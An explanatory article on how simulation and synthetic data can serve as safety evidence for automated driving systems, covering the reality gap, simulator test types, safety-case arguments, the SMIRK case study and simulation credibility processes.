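# Simulation and Synthetic Data as Safety Evidence for Autonomous Systems

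## Simulated testing and the ways it can mislead

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without continuous human control. Developers test these systems on public roads, on closed tracks and in simulation, where a computer model supplies some or all of the surroundings and they observe how the system drives. They also use synthetic data, such as computer-generated camera images, to test single components. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026), a mapping of 235 studies, gives three reasons why road testing alone is not enough. Showing a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres, software changes can require new evidence, and road testing exposes other road users to the failures that developers hope to find.

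Every simulated test relies on models of the road, the traffic, the sensors and the vehicle, and each model only approximates its subject. The reality gap is any difference between a simulated or synthetic thing and its real counterpart. It can make a system pass a simulated test that it would fail in reality, or fail one that it would pass. Simulation credibility means justified trust that a simulation is good enough for one stated decision. The first global rules for driverless vehicles, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026, require manufacturers to show that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

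### An example: braking for a pedestrian

Suppose that an automated car drives along a city street at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, and a pedestrian steps out from between parked vehicles 22 m ahead. The car has to stop before it reaches the pedestrian. Its stopping distance is the distance it covers before the brakes act plus the distance it covers while they slow it:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t the delay and a the deceleration. With a delay of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 7 m/s², illustrative values that are plausible for a dry road, the car needs 6.9 m + 13.8 m = 20.7 m to stop. It stops 1.3 m short of the pedestrian and passes the test.

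The margin is small. If the real system has a delay of 0.6 s, the car needs 22.1 m to stop and hits the pedestrian at about walking pace. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 5 m/s², it needs 26.2 m and hits the pedestrian at about 23 km/h. The car will still pass in a simulator that assumes a dry road and a 0.5 s delay, however many times the developers repeat the run.

### The parts of a simulator

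Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a test set-up into six parts. Each part can be modelled, recorded or physical, and developers mix the three types freely. The table applies this division to the pedestrian test.

| Part | Simulated | Recorded | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario (road, light, weather) | a modelled street | a street rebuilt from survey data | a test track |
| Road users | a pedestrian model | a real pedestrian's logged path | a moving dummy |
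| Sensors | computer-generated camera images | logged camera images | a live camera |
| Localisation (the car's estimate of its own position and speed) | the exact position, straight from the simulator | logged satellite positions | a live receiver |
| Vehicle motion | equations for brakes and tyres | a logged trajectory | a real car |
| Computing hardware | an ordinary workstation | delays measured earlier on the car's computer | the car's own computer |

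The table leaves out the planning software that chooses when to brake because it is part of the system under test, which is the software or vehicle whose safety the test is meant to assess.

The word "real" causes confusion because it is used for both recorded and physical parts. A test on logged camera images has real content, but no car moves during it. In their mapping, Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore record where the content came from separately from whether a physical vehicle was present. They also have a category for parts that combine real and simulated elements in a single run, such as a real street with a virtual pedestrian. They point out that improving the model of one part doesn't close the gaps in the others. For example, a simulator may produce flawless camera images of a pedestrian who walks at constant speed and never hesitates or jumps back, as a frightened person might.

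### Open-loop, closed-loop and in-the-loop tests

A closed-loop test differs from an open-loop test in that the system's actions change what it senses next. In an open-loop test, developers can play a recording of the pedestrian to the car's camera software and count how many frames pass before the software detects a person. The software may also issue a brake command, but the recording continues as if the car had not braked. In a closed-loop test, the brake command slows the simulated car, and the next image shows the view from its new position. Small errors can build up this way because a car that brakes slightly late is closer at the next instant, has a different view of the pedestrian, and may steer differently as a result.

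Open-loop tests take few resources to run and suit narrow questions about a detector, but they cannot show whether the car stops in time. Earlier studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues cite found that offline and online evaluation can identify different inputs as causing failures. ISO's new qualification scheme for virtual test environments (2026) covers both open-loop and closed-loop tests.

Closed-loop tests also differ in how much of the real system they include, and engineers name them by what is "in the loop". In a model-in-the-loop test, the driving logic and the environment are both computational models. A software-in-the-loop test connects the actual driving software to a simulated environment. A hardware-in-the-loop test adds a physical device, typically the car's electronic control unit, and feeds it simulated inputs. In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, a physical car drives, perhaps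 on an empty track, and brakes for a simulated pedestrian. Mixed-reality tests insert the virtual pedestrian into live images from the car's camera, so the background stays real.

These arrangements expose different faults. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries. One said that software simulation may be sufficient for some functional behaviour but cannot reveal hardware failures, delays and other physical effects. The extra 0.1 s in the pedestrian example is a fault of this kind, since it could arise in the car's computer or brake hydraulics, which a software-in-the-loop run does not include. Eight of the nine described tests at the model, software, hardware and vehicle levels, though not always in a fixed order, because teams go back to earlier environments when the software changes. The sample is small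 and not random, as seven of the practitioners came through the researchers' own contacts. Even so, their accounts agree with how the technical literature describes the work.

Papers use the labels for simulated tests inconsistently. In *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities* (2024), "model-in-the-loop" means an open-loop test of a perception model along a fixed trajectory. *The CAT Vehicle Testbed* (2018) uses "hardware in the loop" for a set-up with a real vehicle and its sensors, which others would call vehicle-in-the-loop. "Software-in-the-loop" covers very different simulators, including some that compute only positions and speeds. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021) excludes those because they cannot test an entire system that takes in raw sensor data. Readers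 therefore need to check how each test was set up to judge what it can support.

### Synthetic images and digital twins

Raw sensor data matter more as driving software moves from rule-based to learned systems. One of Song and colleagues' interviewees remarked that developers could often test the older systems with explicit lists of objects, whereas modern learned systems depend on large amounts of sensor data. Instead of an entry such as "pedestrian, 22 m ahead", a learned system needs the image.

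Developers can make such images with a conventional renderer, which draws them from a three-dimensional scene. They can also use a learned model to make a rendered image look like a photograph, or to reconstruct a recorded street and show it from a new viewpoint. All these images are synthetic, even when the model learned their appearance from real photographs. The domain gap is the part of the reality gap that consists of differences between the distributions of synthetic and real sensor data. A learned simulator is one whose scenes, sensor data or behaviour come from a model trained on recorded driving. A world model is a learned simulator that generates new futures in response to the car's actions, without reconstructing a recorded scene.

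A digital twin is a virtual model of a particular vehicle, road or test track that engineers keep matched to the original by measurement. The label doesn't guarantee a close match. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) built a twin of a small camera-equipped car and gave the real and virtual cars identical commands. The real car took 18 cm to brake and the twin about 2 cm less, a difference well within the scatter of the measurements. The twin's right turns were 0.16 m too tight against a real radius of 1.14 m, but its left turns were 0.81 m too tight against a real radius of 1.79 m, an error of 45%. The researchers suspect that the twin's calibration relied on right turns. A comparison using only right turns would have greatly understated the twin's turning error.

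### Four uses of a simulation

How good a simulator has to be depends on the question or decision its results should support. Lambertenghi and colleagues argue that finding failures, comparing software versions, making pass-or-fail assessments and estimating risk on the road require different forms of evidence, and the pedestrian test helps show why.

A developer looking for failures can use a crude simulator, because they can check each failure in a better simulator or on a track. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes Foresee, a tool that finds near misses in simulated runs and then slightly varies the situation around them. Many of the near misses became failures after minimal changes. Such a tool could start from the run that ended 1.3 m from the pedestrian and have the pedestrian step out a moment later each time. The evidence that matters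 here is the share of failures that reproduce outside the simulator. If the search finds no failures, the developer can't conclude anything about safety from it.

A simulator can be used to compare two versions of the software even if its absolute numbers are wrong, as long as it ranks the versions correctly. If the simulated brakes are 10% too strong, both versions stop too soon, and the better one may well still come out ahead. The ranking can be wrong when the versions differ in how much they depend on something the simulator gets wrong. If the new version relies on the texture of clothing to detect people, and the simulator draws every pedestrian in flat grey, the new version will look worse than it is. Running both versions in the same physical tests can show whether the real ranking agrees with the simulated one. The simulator also has to be repeatable, because some simulators give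 different results when the same test is run twice, and that variation can hide a small improvement.

A pass or fail verdict depends on the simulator's absolute accuracy, especially near the threshold. An error of 0.1 s determines the verdict when the pedestrian is 22 m away but makes no difference at 60 m. Verification checks that the simulator correctly implements its model, so it does not help if the model assumes the wrong friction. Finding that error takes validation, which checks the model against the real world for its intended use. A simulator's validated range is the set of conditions in which engineers have compared it with reality and found it accurate enough. A pass on a wet road is weak evidence if every comparison took place on a dry one. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that a verdict may have to remain unresolved if a plausible discrepancy between the simulator and reality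 could change it.

To estimate risk, a developer also needs to know how often pedestrians step out at 22 m, in what weather and at what speeds, across the whole operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions the system is designed for. Scenarios that testers chose for their difficulty do not provide these frequencies. Running more simulations does not correct a faulty model either. If the friction value is wrong, a million runs reduce the statistical noise but not the error, because every run shares it.

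### False confidence and false alarm

A simulator can mislead by giving false confidence, when a system passes in simulation but would fail in reality, or a false alarm, when it fails in simulation but would pass in reality.

Lambertenghi and colleagues found that simulation can both miss real failures and produce failures that don't occur in reality. They tested two driving systems for a small car on matched indoor courses, in software simulation and in reality. One was modular, with separate perception, planning and control, and found obstacles with a depth sensor. The other was end-to-end, a single neural network that turned camera images into driving commands. On a course with one obstacle on a bend and another just after it, the modular system failed none of its 8 simulated runs but 4 of its 8 real ones. When the researchers gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, it completed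 every run in both settings, so the failures came from perception errors that the simulator had not reproduced. On the same course, the end-to-end system failed all 5 simulated runs but none of the 5 real ones. In a room it had never been trained on, it failed none of its 3 simulated runs but all 3 real ones.

The samples are tiny, and a model car in a laboratory is very different from a car on a city street. Still, the experiment shows that a simulator can be too lenient for one system and too harsh for another on the same course, so developers cannot ensure safety by choosing a "strict" simulator. The end-to-end system again failed 5 runs out of 5 when the physical car was in the loop but its camera images were still synthetic. Mixed-reality tests, which insert virtual objects into real camera images, gave the same number of failures as reality in all three comparisons.

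Disagreement of this kind also appears between simulators. *SimFusion* (2026) tested driving software in a fast, simple simulator and skipped the slower, more detailed one when the software passed. It then reran a sample of those passes in the detailed simulator, where 20% failed in an emergency-braking case and 16% failed in another case. Because the detailed simulator is also a model, these figures do not measure how often a pass would be wrong on a real road, but they show how much a pass can depend on the choice of simulator.

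A false alarm takes up engineering time, because someone has to investigate, and perhaps delay a release or book a test track, before finding that the defect was in the simulator. The error tends to come to light because failures attract attention. False confidence, however, can leave a dangerous fault undetected until the car encounters a real pedestrian. Nothing prompts anyone to re-examine a pass, which is why *SimFusion* had to rerun its passing tests deliberately.

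Because the two errors are not equally serious, a developer may reasonably accept more of one to reduce the other. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest stricter acceptance criteria where false confidence is the greater risk, provided that the developer also reports the extra false alarms. Suppose the developer requires the simulated car to stop at least 1.5 m from the pedestrian. The run that ended at 1.3 m now fails, which is correct if the real delay is 0.6 s and the car would have hit the pedestrian, but a false alarm if the delay is 0.5 s and the car would have stopped in time. On the wet road, the real car would need 5.5 m more than the simulated one, and a margin wide enough to cover that would fail almost any car on a dry road. In that case, the developer has to correct the model's friction using a measured value.

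## The argument from a simulated result to a real-world safety claim

In the pedestrian test, the simulated car stopped 1.3 m short. The developer wants to claim that the real car would also avoid the collision on the road, but the simulated result supports this only together with claims about the software, the scenario and the simulator. A safety case organizes such claims into a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, calls for one. Safety engineers call the supporting claims sub-claims. A defeater is a fact or consideration that would undermine a sub-claim.

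### The chain of sub-claims

The table lists the sub-claims for the pedestrian test.

| Sub-claim | Evidence that supports it | A fact that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The tested software is the deployed software | Matching version records and checksums for the code, settings and trained networks | The team retrained the pedestrian detector after the test |
| The scenario description is correct | Street measurements, recordings of real pedestrians, a review of the scenario file | A parked van hides the pedestrian until the car is 19 m away |
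| The simulator is accurate enough for this measurement | Braking tests with the real car at 50 km/h on a dry road | The real car needs 1.5 m more than the simulated one |
| The calculation of the pass criterion is correct | Trial runs with known outcomes, including deliberate collisions | The script measures the gap from the camera instead of the front bumper |
| Any extrapolation beyond the validated range is sound | A physical reason why the model still holds, and some checks outside the range | The road is wet, and every comparison took place on a dry one |
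| The chosen scenarios represent the ODD | Records of where, when and how pedestrians step out | The ODD includes night driving, and every scenario takes place in daylight |

Small facts can invalidate the claim. If the van hides the pedestrian until the car is 19 m away, the car hits the pedestrian at about 18 km/h. If the script measures the gap from a camera 2 m behind the front bumper, a reported gap of 1.3 m is a collision.

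An error of 0.09 s in the delay, or a real deceleration of 6.4 m/s² instead of 7, would alone use up the 1.3 m margin. Smaller errors can also combine, so that with a delay of 0.55 s and a deceleration of 6.7 m/s², the car hits the pedestrian. A developer who tests a camera-based system also needs evidence that its neural network responds to synthetic images as it does to real ones.

The claim about this one scenario does not depend on the scenarios representing the ODD, but the developer needs them to be representative to generalise from the pedestrian at 22 m to pedestrians who step out anywhere the car may drive.

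### Deductive and inductive steps

In a deductive step, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. In an inductive step, the premises only make the conclusion likely. The final step of the pedestrian argument can be deductive. Let E be an upper limit on how much longer the real stopping distance is than the simulated one. Then:

real margin ≥ simulated margin − E

If E is 0.8 m, the real car stops at least 0.5 m short. But the value of E comes from induction. Engineers may have braked the real car twenty times on a track without finding a difference above 0.8 m, but the claim also covers other days, other tyres and other cars of the same model. The sub-claims about the scenario and the ODD are also inductive, because they generalise from measured streets to unmeasured ones. The comparison of software versions comes closest to deduction, since two files with the same checksum are almost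 certainly identical.

In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) adopt computer scientist John Rushby's suggestion that a safety case use deduction for its internal steps and induction only for its lowest claims, which rest directly on evidence. A reviewer who accepts those claims then has to accept the conclusion, so any disagreement is about a particular piece of evidence.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) also separate the two kinds of reasoning in a set of argument templates for autonomous systems with machine-learning components, written for Dstl, the British defence research laboratory. Their arguments use five kinds of step: splitting a claim into parts, making it more precise, calculating a value, attaching evidence, and replacing a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent object. Each step has a side claim that justifies it. A simulated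 test replaces a claim about the real car with a claim about the simulated one, and the side claim is that the two are equivalent for the purpose. Bloomfield and colleagues often leave side claims out of their diagrams for brevity, but add that a real application has to state and justify them. Omitting the equivalence claim from a safety case would hide the weakest part of its simulation evidence.

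### Defeaters and types of trial

Bloomfield and colleagues take the idea of defeaters from informal logic and distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, such as a track test in which the real car hits a dummy at 22 m. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt a claim without showing that it is false. For example, if an engineer learns that nobody measured the real brake delay, the car may well stop in time, but the simulated run is no longer a good reason to think so.

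In the templates, authors attach defeaters to the claims they threaten, then reassess their confidence after dealing with the defeaters. Bloomfield and colleagues regard how to calculate that confidence as a research topic, and expect that it will often come down to judging the remaining doubts insignificant. This is a weakness of the method, because two assessors can agree on the defeaters but disagree about whether the answers to them suffice.

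Their comparison of trial types shows which doubts each leaves open. When both the machine-learning component and its environment are virtual, engineers can stage accidents without danger, repeat them and monitor everything, but the input may be unrealistic and there is no feedback from a bumpy or wet surface. Hardware-in-the-loop tests build trust in the hardware, but the vehicle may still not move, and participants may behave differently than they would on a road. A test track provides real input, sometimes including unplanned events, at low risk to others, but its results are harder to repeat and faults are harder to trace. Road trials have the same drawbacks and give engineers no control over the environment.

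A developer can combine these strengths in the pedestrian test by varying the pedestrian's position thousands of times in simulation and measuring the stopping distance on a track. Bloomfield and colleagues similarly recommend a hierarchy of simulators when one simulator's fidelity is insufficient, with focused trials of whatever the simulators handle badly. They also suggest injecting faults based on known incidents and examining the distribution of test cases to address the doubt that trials miss critical situations.

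### Linking perception errors to crashes

Testing a pedestrian detector on simulated or recorded data might show that it misses pedestrians in 1% of images, but the safety claim is about crashes. The templates by Bloomfield and colleagues include sample claims at both levels, such as a crash rate for the vehicle and an 87% detection rate for traffic lights. Salay and colleagues object that nothing in those templates connects the two levels, and they provide their own template to connect them, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP).

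Its top claim sets a limit on the probability that, at a randomly chosen moment of driving, the car is in a crash caused by a perception error. The template divides this limit among dangerous patterns, each of which combines a driving scenario with a sequence of perception errors. For each pattern:

crash probability ≤ exposure × error rate × crash rate

In the pedestrian example, exposure is the probability that a given moment completes a scenario in which someone steps out close ahead. The error rate is the probability that, in such a scenario, the detector misses the person for long enough to matter. The crash rate is the probability that a crash follows such a miss. Suppose the upper limits on these probabilities are 10⁻⁷, 10⁻³ and, conservatively, 1. Their product is 10⁻¹⁰, which at ten moments a second means at most one such crash in about 280,000 hours of driving, on average. The steps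 so far are deductive, so the uncertainty is in the three limits.

Salay and colleagues propose two uses of simulation. Engineers can insert perception errors into randomly chosen scenarios to measure the crash rate. They can also check that the suspected error pattern preceded every simulated crash, because a crash without it would show that the pattern is incomplete. When engineers insert the errors themselves, the simulator needs accurate braking and traffic but not realistic camera images. If the detector processes ten images a second, one additional missed image delays braking by 0.1 s, which is enough to cause a collision at 22 m.

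The error rate has to come from tests of the detector, and those tests measure errors in single images. To calculate the probability of several errors in a row, engineers need to know whether the errors are independent. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of images and five misses in a row are dangerous. If the misses are independent, the probability of five in a row is 10⁻¹⁰. If a dark coat causes them all, it could be close to 1%. Salay and colleagues therefore require a separate calculation for each external condition. In their example, rain may cause independent errors in the estimated position of an oncoming car, but an unusual reflective surface causes the same error repeatedly.

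The template also reserves part of the limit for dangerous patterns that nobody identified. A list of pre-crash scenarios from the US road safety agency accounts for 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, and Salay and colleagues suggest that the remaining 0.6% could be a starting point for the size of that part. They acknowledge that this assumes data on human-caused crashes apply to automated cars. That assumption is questionable for errors that human drivers seldom make, such as braking for an object that is not there.

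### Inputs outside the tested conditions

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, deal with untested conditions by assuming the worst. They treat every input from outside the tested scope as a failure:

p ≤ p_test × (1 − p_out) + p_out

Here p is the probability of a dangerous failure in use, p_test an upper limit on the failure rate within the tested scope, and p_out the share of inputs from outside it. Kläs and colleagues give the example of a component that recognises stop signs in Germany and may miss at most 0.2% of them. If the component never leaves its scope, it must miss fewer than 149 signs in a test of 100,000 images to meet that limit at a confidence level of 99.99%. If 0.05% of its inputs come from outside the scope, for instance because the car crosses into France, the permitted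 miss rate within the scope falls to about 0.15%, which allows just over 100 misses in the same test. They also let p_out grow over time as signs and streets change, so a test result gradually becomes weaker evidence even if the software stays the same.

The same rule can apply to a simulator's validated range. Suppose that 2% of pedestrian encounters happen on wet roads and that engineers have validated the simulator only on dry ones. Unless the developer can justify extrapolating to wet roads, they have to count those 2% as failures, even if the simulated car never hit anyone. The estimate of p_out is also uncertain. Kläs and colleagues say that p_out usually cannot be estimated from statistics alone, and they recommend a pessimistic estimate based on usage data and expert judgement.

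### SMIRK, a safety case built in a simulator

Few complete safety cases are public. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for the machine-learning part of SMIRK, an open-source emergency-braking system that runs only in the commercial simulator Pro-SiVIC. The safety case follows AMLAS, a University of York method that prescribes 34 pieces of documentation.

SMIRK's radar detects an object ahead. If the car would reach the object in less than 4 seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, then checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. If the detection also passes a rule-based plausibility check, the car brakes at full power. The anomaly detector is meant to prevent ghost braking, which is braking when there is no pedestrian. Borg and colleagues consider ghost braking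 potentially fatal because the driver has no chance to counteract it.

They chose an easy ODD. The vehicle drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who walks or runs at constant speed. For training and testing, they generated 4,928 scenarios with eight human models and 100 scenarios with simple shapes such as cones. Engineers who had not developed the network then tested it on images of three human models absent from its training data: a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. The table gives the results as shares of all images or image sequences within the stated distance, including the few without a pedestrian.

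| Measure | Limit in the test | Without anomaly detector | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Without its anomaly detector, which is meant to reject unfamiliar objects, SMIRK exceeds the limit for false detections. Adding the detector solves that problem but raises the number of images in which SMIRK misses a pedestrian within 50 m from 165 to 2,927. Over nine-tenths of the additional misses occur because the detector also rejects the construction worker as unfamiliar. SMIRK misses the worker in 54 images without the detector and in 2,600 with it.

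Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but they tested image sequences against a looser limit than the written one. The written requirement is that 99% of the sequences contain no more than one miss, which allows 1% to fail. The test allowed 3%, and the final result of 2.3% meets only that limit.

Borg and colleagues then tested the whole system in 25 pedestrian scenarios, selected from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of parameter values occurred at least once. SMIRK passed all 25, even though two ended in a collision, because a pass only required braking to start. This criterion matches SMIRK's own requirement, since the system is meant to reduce the impact speed when a collision is inevitable. The 25 passes therefore do not support a claim that the car avoids collisions. In one crash, the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 m/s. In the other, a pedestrian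 ran towards the car from 20 m away, and the car hit them at 15.99 m/s after starting at 16 m/s. With the delay and deceleration from the 22 m example, the car would have slowed by around 4 m/s before impact. They say only that the system braked but barely reduced the speed, so it is unclear whether the cause lies in the software, the simulated brakes or the scenario.

Two of the sub-claims hold for SMIRK almost by definition. SMIRK is designed to operate in Pro-SiVIC, the same simulator used to test it, so nobody has to show that the simulator matches a real road. Borg and colleagues also took the ODD's pedestrians from the simulator's object catalogue, in which all the children are boys and all the road workers are men. The test pedestrians represent the ODD because it includes only pedestrians from that catalogue. For a real car, these two sub-claims would be among the hardest to support.

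Borg and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits. They warn that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle, and they have not systematically analysed how the safety case would carry over to one. They expect the requirements to carry over and the work on data and deployment to change most. The simulated scenes contain only scripted objects, so the data included few examples of things that are not pedestrians. All the pedestrians have the same radar signature, as do all the simple shapes, and more elaborate signatures might have changed the system test results. The anomaly detector was so unreliable at close range that they switched it off for objects nearer than 10 m. They recommend comparing the work with physical tests and repeating it in other simulators, since they had earlier found that very similar scenarios can produce considerably different results.

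### The objection that validation is impossible

A more general objection applies to any safety case that relies on a simulator. In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system, in the sense of showing that it is true. Natural systems are open, so scientists never know all the influences on them or all the values a model needs. A model can also match observations and still be wrong, because a different model could have made the same prediction and two errors can cancel out. On this view, observations can confirm a model to some degree but never prove it true, and models are mainly useful for guiding further study.

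The braking example shows how errors can cancel. Suppose the real car has a delay of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 7 m/s², and the simulator uses 0.3 s and 5.8 m/s². At 50 km/h, the real car stops in 20.7 m and the simulated one in 20.8 m, so the simulator looks accurate. At 70 km/h, the real car stops in 36.7 m and the simulated one in 38.4 m, which could cause false alarms. At 30 km/h, the real car stops in 9.1 m and the simulated one in 8.5 m, which could give false confidence.

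The usual reply is that a model can be validated in this context without being shown to be true. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing Ecological Models*, held that a valid model is acceptable for its intended use because it meets stated performance requirements. By this standard, the simulator with two wrong values is valid for predicting stopping distance at 50 km/h on a dry road if an error of 0.1 m is acceptable. It is not valid at 30 or 70 km/h if the decision depends on a difference of half a metre. Track tests at several speeds can support or refute a claim of validity, and would also reveal that the two values are wrong.

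The reply works well within the validated range but is weaker where the argument depends on extrapolation or on the scenarios representing the operational design domain (ODD). Roads are also open systems, in which tyres wear, streets change and people behave unexpectedly. Unlike scientists forecasting groundwater flow over centuries, engineers can repeat a braking test, but they cannot compare a simulated pedestrian with behaviour that nobody has yet observed.

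## The credible simulation process

If a simulator is valid only for its intended use, reviewers need to know what that use was, which checks engineers ran for it and who accepted the remaining doubts. For the pedestrian test, this information may be scattered among a brake supplier, a tyre laboratory and the team that wrote the driving software. Some companies therefore follow a process that specifies in advance what engineers must record and who must accept it.

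SET Level, a German research project, developed a credible simulation process for automated driving between March 2019 and October 2022. Its 20 partners included BMW, Volkswagen, Bosch and the German Aerospace Center. According to the project's final report, *Gemeinsamer Schlussbericht für das Projekt SET Level* (Rude, Köster et al., 2023), the ideas came from prostep ivip, an industry association for digital product development, and the project handed its expanded version back to the association to maintain. The partners realised only during the project that they needed a process for running simulations as well as one for building models.

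### From a question to a documented decision

prostep ivip's *Guard Rails for "Simulation Credibility Standards and Recommendation"* (2024) describes three linked processes. In the Credible Decision Process, a decision-maker states the decision the company has to make, the criteria for making it, and the consequences of getting it wrong. If the decision needs a simulated result, the decision-maker sends a request to a simulation engineer, who follows the Credible Simulation Process. If the engineer needs a new model, a further request starts the Credible Modelling Process, possibly at another company.

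The initial question for a simulation can come from a safety case. *Application of SET Level results in the VVMethods Project* (Galbas, Neurohr et al., 2022) shows how engineers can derive the simulation's aim, the system under test and its environment from a claim in the safety argument. The simulation result is then used as evidence for that claim.

The table follows the seven phases of the Credible Simulation Process, with illustrative details for the pedestrian test.

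| Phase | Work in the pedestrian test | What the phase produces |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse the task | Agree on the question: does this software stop the car for a pedestrian 22 m ahead, at 50 km/h on a dry road? | A written question, intended use and required credibility |
| Define the requirements | Decide that simulated and real stopping distances may differ by at most 0.8 m | Testable requirements for models, parameters, test cases and simulation software |
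| Design the set-up | Choose a tyre model, a friction value and a time step | A specification with a reason for each choice |
| Implement it | Build or obtain the models, connect them and look for coding errors | A working simulation and its verification results |
| Run it | Vary the pedestrian's position and timing thousands of times | Results, with the versions and settings behind them |
| Evaluate the results | Compare the model with track tests and estimate the uncertainty | A verdict with a confidence range |
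| Fulfil the request | Return the verdict and its limits to the decision-maker | A delivery that the decision-maker can accept or reject |

Engineers repeat phases as they learn more. The first two phases need close cooperation with product experts, because a simulation engineer may not know, for example, that worn brake pads matter. For a new kind of product, the experts also have to help judge the models and results, since nobody yet knows which effects are safe to neglect. For a mature product, engineers can reuse test catalogues and automate much of the work. The Credible Modelling Process follows a similar sequence, from analysing the modelling task to finishing the model, and includes comparing the model with real data.

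The simulation engineer is responsible for the safeguards and for an understandable report. The decision-maker judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable and makes the decision. prostep ivip allows one person to hold both roles, which suits a small team but means no second person checks the work. *Simulation Credibility Assessment* (prostep ivip, 2025) describes a stricter rule at ZF, a car-parts manufacturer, where a board of test, simulation and product experts must verify the engineer's assessment and release it before anyone can use the model in a test plan.

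### How much credibility a decision needs

The required effort depends on what is at stake. NASA-STD-7009, the US space agency's standard for models and simulations, is an early example of graded credibility. Its 2016 version scores eight factors from 0 to 4: the origin of the data behind the model, verification, validation, the origin of the inputs, uncertainty, the robustness of the results, the model's history of use, and the management of the process. A score of 0 means there is too little evidence to judge. In *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough*, Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues (2026) consider the current 2024 version best suited to highly critical simulations because of the effort it takes.

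ASME V&V 40, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 2018 for computer models of medical devices, bases the evidence a model needs on its risk. Engineers first state the question the model will help answer and the model's context of use, which corresponds to its intended use. They then rate the model's risk by how much it influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. Higher risk calls for more rigorous evidence on each credibility factor, such as how closely the test conditions match the conditions of use.

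Bosch combines the same two ratings in a matrix, which prostep ivip offers as a model for a future standard. The consequence scale, adapted from NASA's, runs from negligible to catastrophic, which for safety means permanent disability or death. Influence runs from negligible, when physical tests will supply other data, to controlling, when no other information exists. For the pedestrian test, the consequence is catastrophic whatever the developer does, but the developer can reduce the simulation's influence by also driving at a dummy on a track. *Towards Continuous Simulation Credibility Assessment* (2022), by Ahmann, Le and colleagues, follows on from SET Level's work on credibility and adds a third rating, the probability that the failure occurs at least once in the product's lifetime.

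prostep ivip's 2025 paper instead assigns one of four levels according to the purpose of the simulation.

| Level | Purpose | What the simulation has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trend behaviour | Compare early design alternatives | Show roughly which alternative is better |
| 2. Quantitative predictions | Prepare physical tests | Predict well enough that the prototype should pass |
| 3. Design evaluation | Replace some physical tests | Prove its accuracy statistically in the main working range |
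| 4. Virtual verification and validation | Replace all physical tests of a requirement | Cover the full working range, analyse the main uncertainties and keep reproducible records |

Each level sets minimum requirements for process maturity, staff qualifications, verification, and validation with uncertainty quantification. Companies choose how to meet these requirements and define the staff qualifications themselves.

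The examples in the white paper leave it unclear how the stakes affect the level. Simulations of a steering rod's breaking strength and of a windscreen-wiper arm both need Level 3, because both serve to evaluate a design. Yet the steering rod needs a much more extensive test plan, since a break could kill someone. For a window motor, however, the white paper derives Level 2 from the consequences of a wrong choice, a loss of about €20,000 and three weeks. Two simulations at Level 3 may therefore have had very different amounts of scrutiny, and a reviewer also has to look at the consequence rating.

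A single level does make results easier to use. The white paper describes engineers who physically tested a steering system for overload, although they already had simulation results, because the simulation report did not state whether the system met its requirements. prostep ivip wants decision-makers to get a plain verdict without interpreting curves. But the verdict can lose its conditions as it is passed on, for example when "stops in time on a dry road" becomes "stops in time".

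Bosch has so far avoided assigning an overall level. Its assessors grade up to 15 activities from a (nothing done) to d (the recommended maximum) and examine what could go wrong with each. These separate grades can show, for example, that the code checks are excellent but the test conditions are unrepresentative. However, Bosch also plans to adopt the four levels.

### Grading the pedestrian test

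Suppose the developer wants to vary the pedestrian's position in thousands of simulated runs and confirm only a few of them on a track, which calls for Level 3. The developer has the verification and validation plan that Level 3 requires, and halving the simulator's time step changes the stopping distance by only 1 cm. Suppose also that the assessors accept the process, the staff and the verification at Level 3.

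The validation reaches only Level 2. Its evidence consists of the 20 braking tests from the earlier argument, all at 50 km/h on a dry road, which showed no difference above 0.8 m. If the tests are independent and representative, they show with 95% confidence only that fewer than 14% of such stops would exceed that difference. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 tests without a larger difference. The car's main working range also includes lower speeds and wet roads, which the tests don't cover.

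Because every factor has to meet the minimum for a level, the simulation as a whole is at Level 2. The developer can use it to choose which situations to test on the track but not to justify fewer track tests. Reaching Level 3 would require braking tests at several speeds on wet and dry surfaces. The developer could also narrow the intended use to dry roads at 50 km/h, which would reduce the testing but leave the safety case without evidence for the rest of the ODD.

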